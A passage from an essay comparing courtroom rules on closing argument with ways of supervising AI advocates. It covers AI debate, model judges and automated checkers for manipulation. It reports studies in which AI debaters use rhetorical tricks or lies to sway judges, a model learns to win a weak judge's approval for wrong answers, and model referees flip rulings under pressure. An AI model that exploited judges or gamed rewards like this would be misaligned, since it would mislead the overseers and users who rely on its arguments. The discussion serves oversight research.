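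Judges order jurors not to research the case, partly out of fairness to the parties. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Peter Cane, who says a fair hearing includes the right to a decision based only on material that the parties could answer. But the order also leaves jurors unable to check an invented fact. A juror who hears that the street lamp outside the corner shop was broken can't go and look. Chatbot users are free to check what they read, so the ban on unsworn testimony should matter less to those who do. But a model can make dozens of claims in ten minutes, and few people will check them all.

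### Do courts really follow rules?

In *Actually Existing Rules For Closing Argument* (2006), Jean Goodwin, who studies how people argue, examined how American judges and commentators explain their decisions about closing argument. The appendix compares fourteen published lists of prohibitions. The golden rule ban and the ban on appeals to passion or prejudice each appear on twelve of them, but judges apply the two very differently.

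When judges apply the ban on golden rule arguments, they state it, decide how far it reaches and compare it with what the lawyer said. In one criminal case, the prosecutor asked jurors whether they had left $23,000 on the bed when they went out that morning. The court decided that the prosecutor was appealing to their common sense and not asking them to put themselves in anyone's place.

The ban on passion and prejudice works differently. Attempts to define it are circular, because they forbid "improper" appeals without explaining what makes an appeal improper. Goodwin found that judges use practical reasoning instead. They decide who is responsible for keeping the argument fair, usually the trial judge. They weigh the goal of forceful argument against the need for a fair trial. Then they consider whatever features of the situation seem to matter, from a list that is never complete. In *Whitehead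 v. Food Max*, for example, the Fifth Circuit considered the lawyer's remarks together rather than asking whether each was bad enough on its own. The court also held it against him that he kept stressing that Kmart was a national company after the judge had sustained objections.

On Goodwin's account, anyone can apply a rule from outside an argument, but only a participant can do this kind of practical reasoning. A developer could therefore copy the golden rule ban into a model's instructions. Copying the ban on passion and prejudice would achieve much less, because a judge has to decide what that ban prohibits.

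The best reply is that participants other than the judge can reason this way too. Goodwin notes that lawyers are also responsible for their own conduct. A developer can likewise train an AI advocate to weigh goals and circumstances rather than match phrases, which is roughly what Anthropic attempts with Claude's constitution. But the advocate would then be ruling on its own speech, and courts have never relied on lawyers' self-restraint alone, even though they expect it.

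Goodwin also overstates the contrast. Applying the golden rule ban takes judgement too, since federal courts disagree about whether it covers liability and state courts disagree about whether it covers hints. Much of the ban on passion depends on whether a feeling is relevant to a claim, which an outsider can often tell from a transcript. Anyone who knows what Viereck was charged with can see that the fighting in Bataan was irrelevant. A word like "combative" in *Henderson* is harder to assess without practical reasoning, because it was tied to the evidence but also played on a bias. The rules can therefore work without a judge in clear cases, but someone has to be responsible for deciding the others.

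### AI debate

Some uses of AI advocates resemble a trial more than a chat does. In the insurance example, the file serves as a record and the policy defines the question. If the insurer had its own AI advocate argue against the claim, the human reviewer would also hear from an opponent.

Researchers call this arrangement AI debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and the proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth.

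*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early test. Two debaters argued about questions on science fiction stories that they could read and the judges could not. One defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, over three rounds of short arguments. Software marked a debater's quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and as unverified if it didn't, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

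Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after hearing from a single AI adviser and 60 per cent with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent. AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made a lone adviser more persuasive.

The verified quotations gave judges a small trial record. AI judges did worse without quotations because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Khan and colleagues warn that such a debater could invent another story. The verification tool couldn't stop a debater from quoting a real passage out of context, but the opponent could quote the rest. Some AI judges also believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, much as courts fear that jurors will ignore theirs.

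Later experiments support having an opponent, at least for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by about 1. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent after they heard a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in earlier experiments of this kind happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing lawyer can point the jury to such evidence.

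An opponent doesn't neutralise every trick, though. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects and could use only facts from the story, so the debates had a closed record and a defined question. In most versions, one debater used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or an ordering of facts meant to fix an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, although the results were too uncertain to show that any one trick worked by itself. Courts generally tolerate all four, so a debater could follow the rules of closing argument and still benefit from these tricks.

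This result may exaggerate the danger. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the same tricks may usually have less effect. They also left the other debater's words unchanged, so that debater, unlike an opposing lawyer, had no chance to point out the trick.

An opponent can help a judge, but it can also exploit the judge's biases. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. When the researchers added one, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. But in early attempts the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which the judge favoured, so the researchers had to impose a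 word limit.

So an opponent helps most when something else limits how both sides argue. Even a well-run debate may become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways of testing oversight, in which debate did best but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Could a model detect violations?

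Where there is no judge, a second model might check for violations, but it would have to understand each rule well enough to apply it to new wording. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on simple rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs to prevent disruption by unruly pets. A well-trained guide dog violates only the wording of that rule, and a squawking parrot violates only its purpose. The models gave weight to both wording and purpose, much as people did. In the first experiment, which used four models, this was true even of cases the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended.

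A checker would need the same skill to recognise a disguised golden rule argument, such as the briefcase story in *Allen v. Patel*. The models' answers also varied less than people's, which would make a checker's rulings more consistent but could hide how debatable some of them were.

A model's accuracy at detecting manipulation depends heavily on how hard the examples are. Akbulut and colleagues used a model to label eight manipulative cues in their AI conversations. It was 95 per cent accurate on one set of replies, but on a harder set with many borderline cases, it matched human raters only 57 per cent of the time. Experts who labelled a few of the hard examples agreed with the model more than those raters had, so some of the mismatch probably came from rater error.

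Even trained people often disagree about how manipulative an AI is. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two annotators rated 17 conversations on a five-point scale and gave the same rating to only 35 per cent of them. Yet their ratings separated the conversations with a manipulative AI from the others almost perfectly. People may therefore agree that an AI is manipulating someone without agreeing on how much.

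*PRISON* (2025) reports that human annotators accepted 92 per cent of 6,000 labels from GPT-4o. However, the annotators checked the model's labels instead of choosing their own, which may produce more agreement. One recurring mistake was a label of psychological manipulation where the annotators saw none.

None of these studies tested the courtroom rules, some of which should be easier to apply than a general idea of manipulation. But even a good checker could raise many false alarms, because most sentences break no rule. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 sentences break a rule, a checker that catches 94 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would give 589 warnings. Of these, 495 would be wrong, which is more than four out of five.

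### Models as judges and simulated jurors

A model that referees a whole argument, rather than single sentences, can itself become a target of persuasion. Suttle and Lillis tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of other or similar models judged them. The researchers assigned sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if its skill made no difference.

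Every judge favoured some advocates over others. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. This may not be a fault, because a good judge should find better arguments more convincing. Advocates also did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that substance had some effect.

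When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the arguments, the winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, although the order should not have mattered. For the large commercial models, the range was 11 to 18 per cent.

Some judges also gave way when an advocate challenged their decision. The researchers first asked one set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a ruling without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the losing side. Claude changed its answer 11 per cent of the time when it saw only the facts and the new argument, but 55 per cent of the time when it also saw its own earlier ruling. An AI advocate that could argue with such a judge after losing might often get the ruling reversed.

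In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political outlooks in 500 invented criminal cases. For most models, about 70 to 80 per cent of verdicts stayed the same when the defendant made a statement. For 15 of the 20, the statement made verdicts slightly harsher on average. Emotional force and remorse made some models more lenient and others harsher. Whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics had a more consistent effect, though it should not count at all. But the models were playing partisan characters, so this doesn't show that a model told to be neutral would have the same bias.

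Stronger models reduce these problems but don't remove them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict 32 per cent of the time for a small model and 12 to 15 per cent for stronger ones. Meaningless padding in an answer also influenced the stronger models less.

A jury of models wouldn't necessarily help, because copies of the small model made almost the same mistakes. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three copies of Claude discussed their verdicts after a debate. When outnumbered, copies given a correct starting belief gave up the right answer 26 per cent of the time, while those given a false one switched to the right answer only 18 per cent of the time.

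These weaknesses suggest giving a model referee narrow questions. A person can quickly check the answer to "Does the plumber's report support this sentence?" against the file. Length, order and style have much more room to influence the answer to a broad question such as "Which advocate argued more fairly?" If a question involves comparing two arguments, the operator should ask it again with the order reversed, and send the case to a person if the answer changes.

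### Mistakes in both directions

An overly strict referee removes arguments that people were entitled to make, as the trial judge did in the 2026 Fourth Circuit case. People may rely on unsupported claims if the referee is too lenient, and the same model may repeat the fault in thousands of conversations.

Courts limit both kinds of mistake by saving the most drastic remedies for serious harm. Similarly, a checker that flags a possible violation could send the message back to the AI advocate for a source or a rewrite, and the operator could block a message only when the violation is clear. False alarms would be easier to tolerate if they only sent a message back.

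Close cases would still need human judgement, and experts may not agree on them. When Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely better than chance. Judging persuasiveness is different from judging fairness, but the disagreement is still a reason to publish the reasoning behind each decision and allow appeals, as courts do.

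The company that runs the AI advocate has the transcripts, but it has an interest in keeping customers who want to win. A regulator would be more independent but could read only a tiny share of the conversations. An outside panel that published its rulings would be closest to an appeals court, and the company could send it cases where the checker's answers were unstable.

If such a panel relied on complaints, it would learn far more about excessive strictness than about manipulation, because people notice when a referee blocks an argument made on their behalf but often don't know when they have been misled. Criminal appeals have a similar gap, since prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal. To find manipulation that nobody reports, the panel would also need to review a random sample of conversations.
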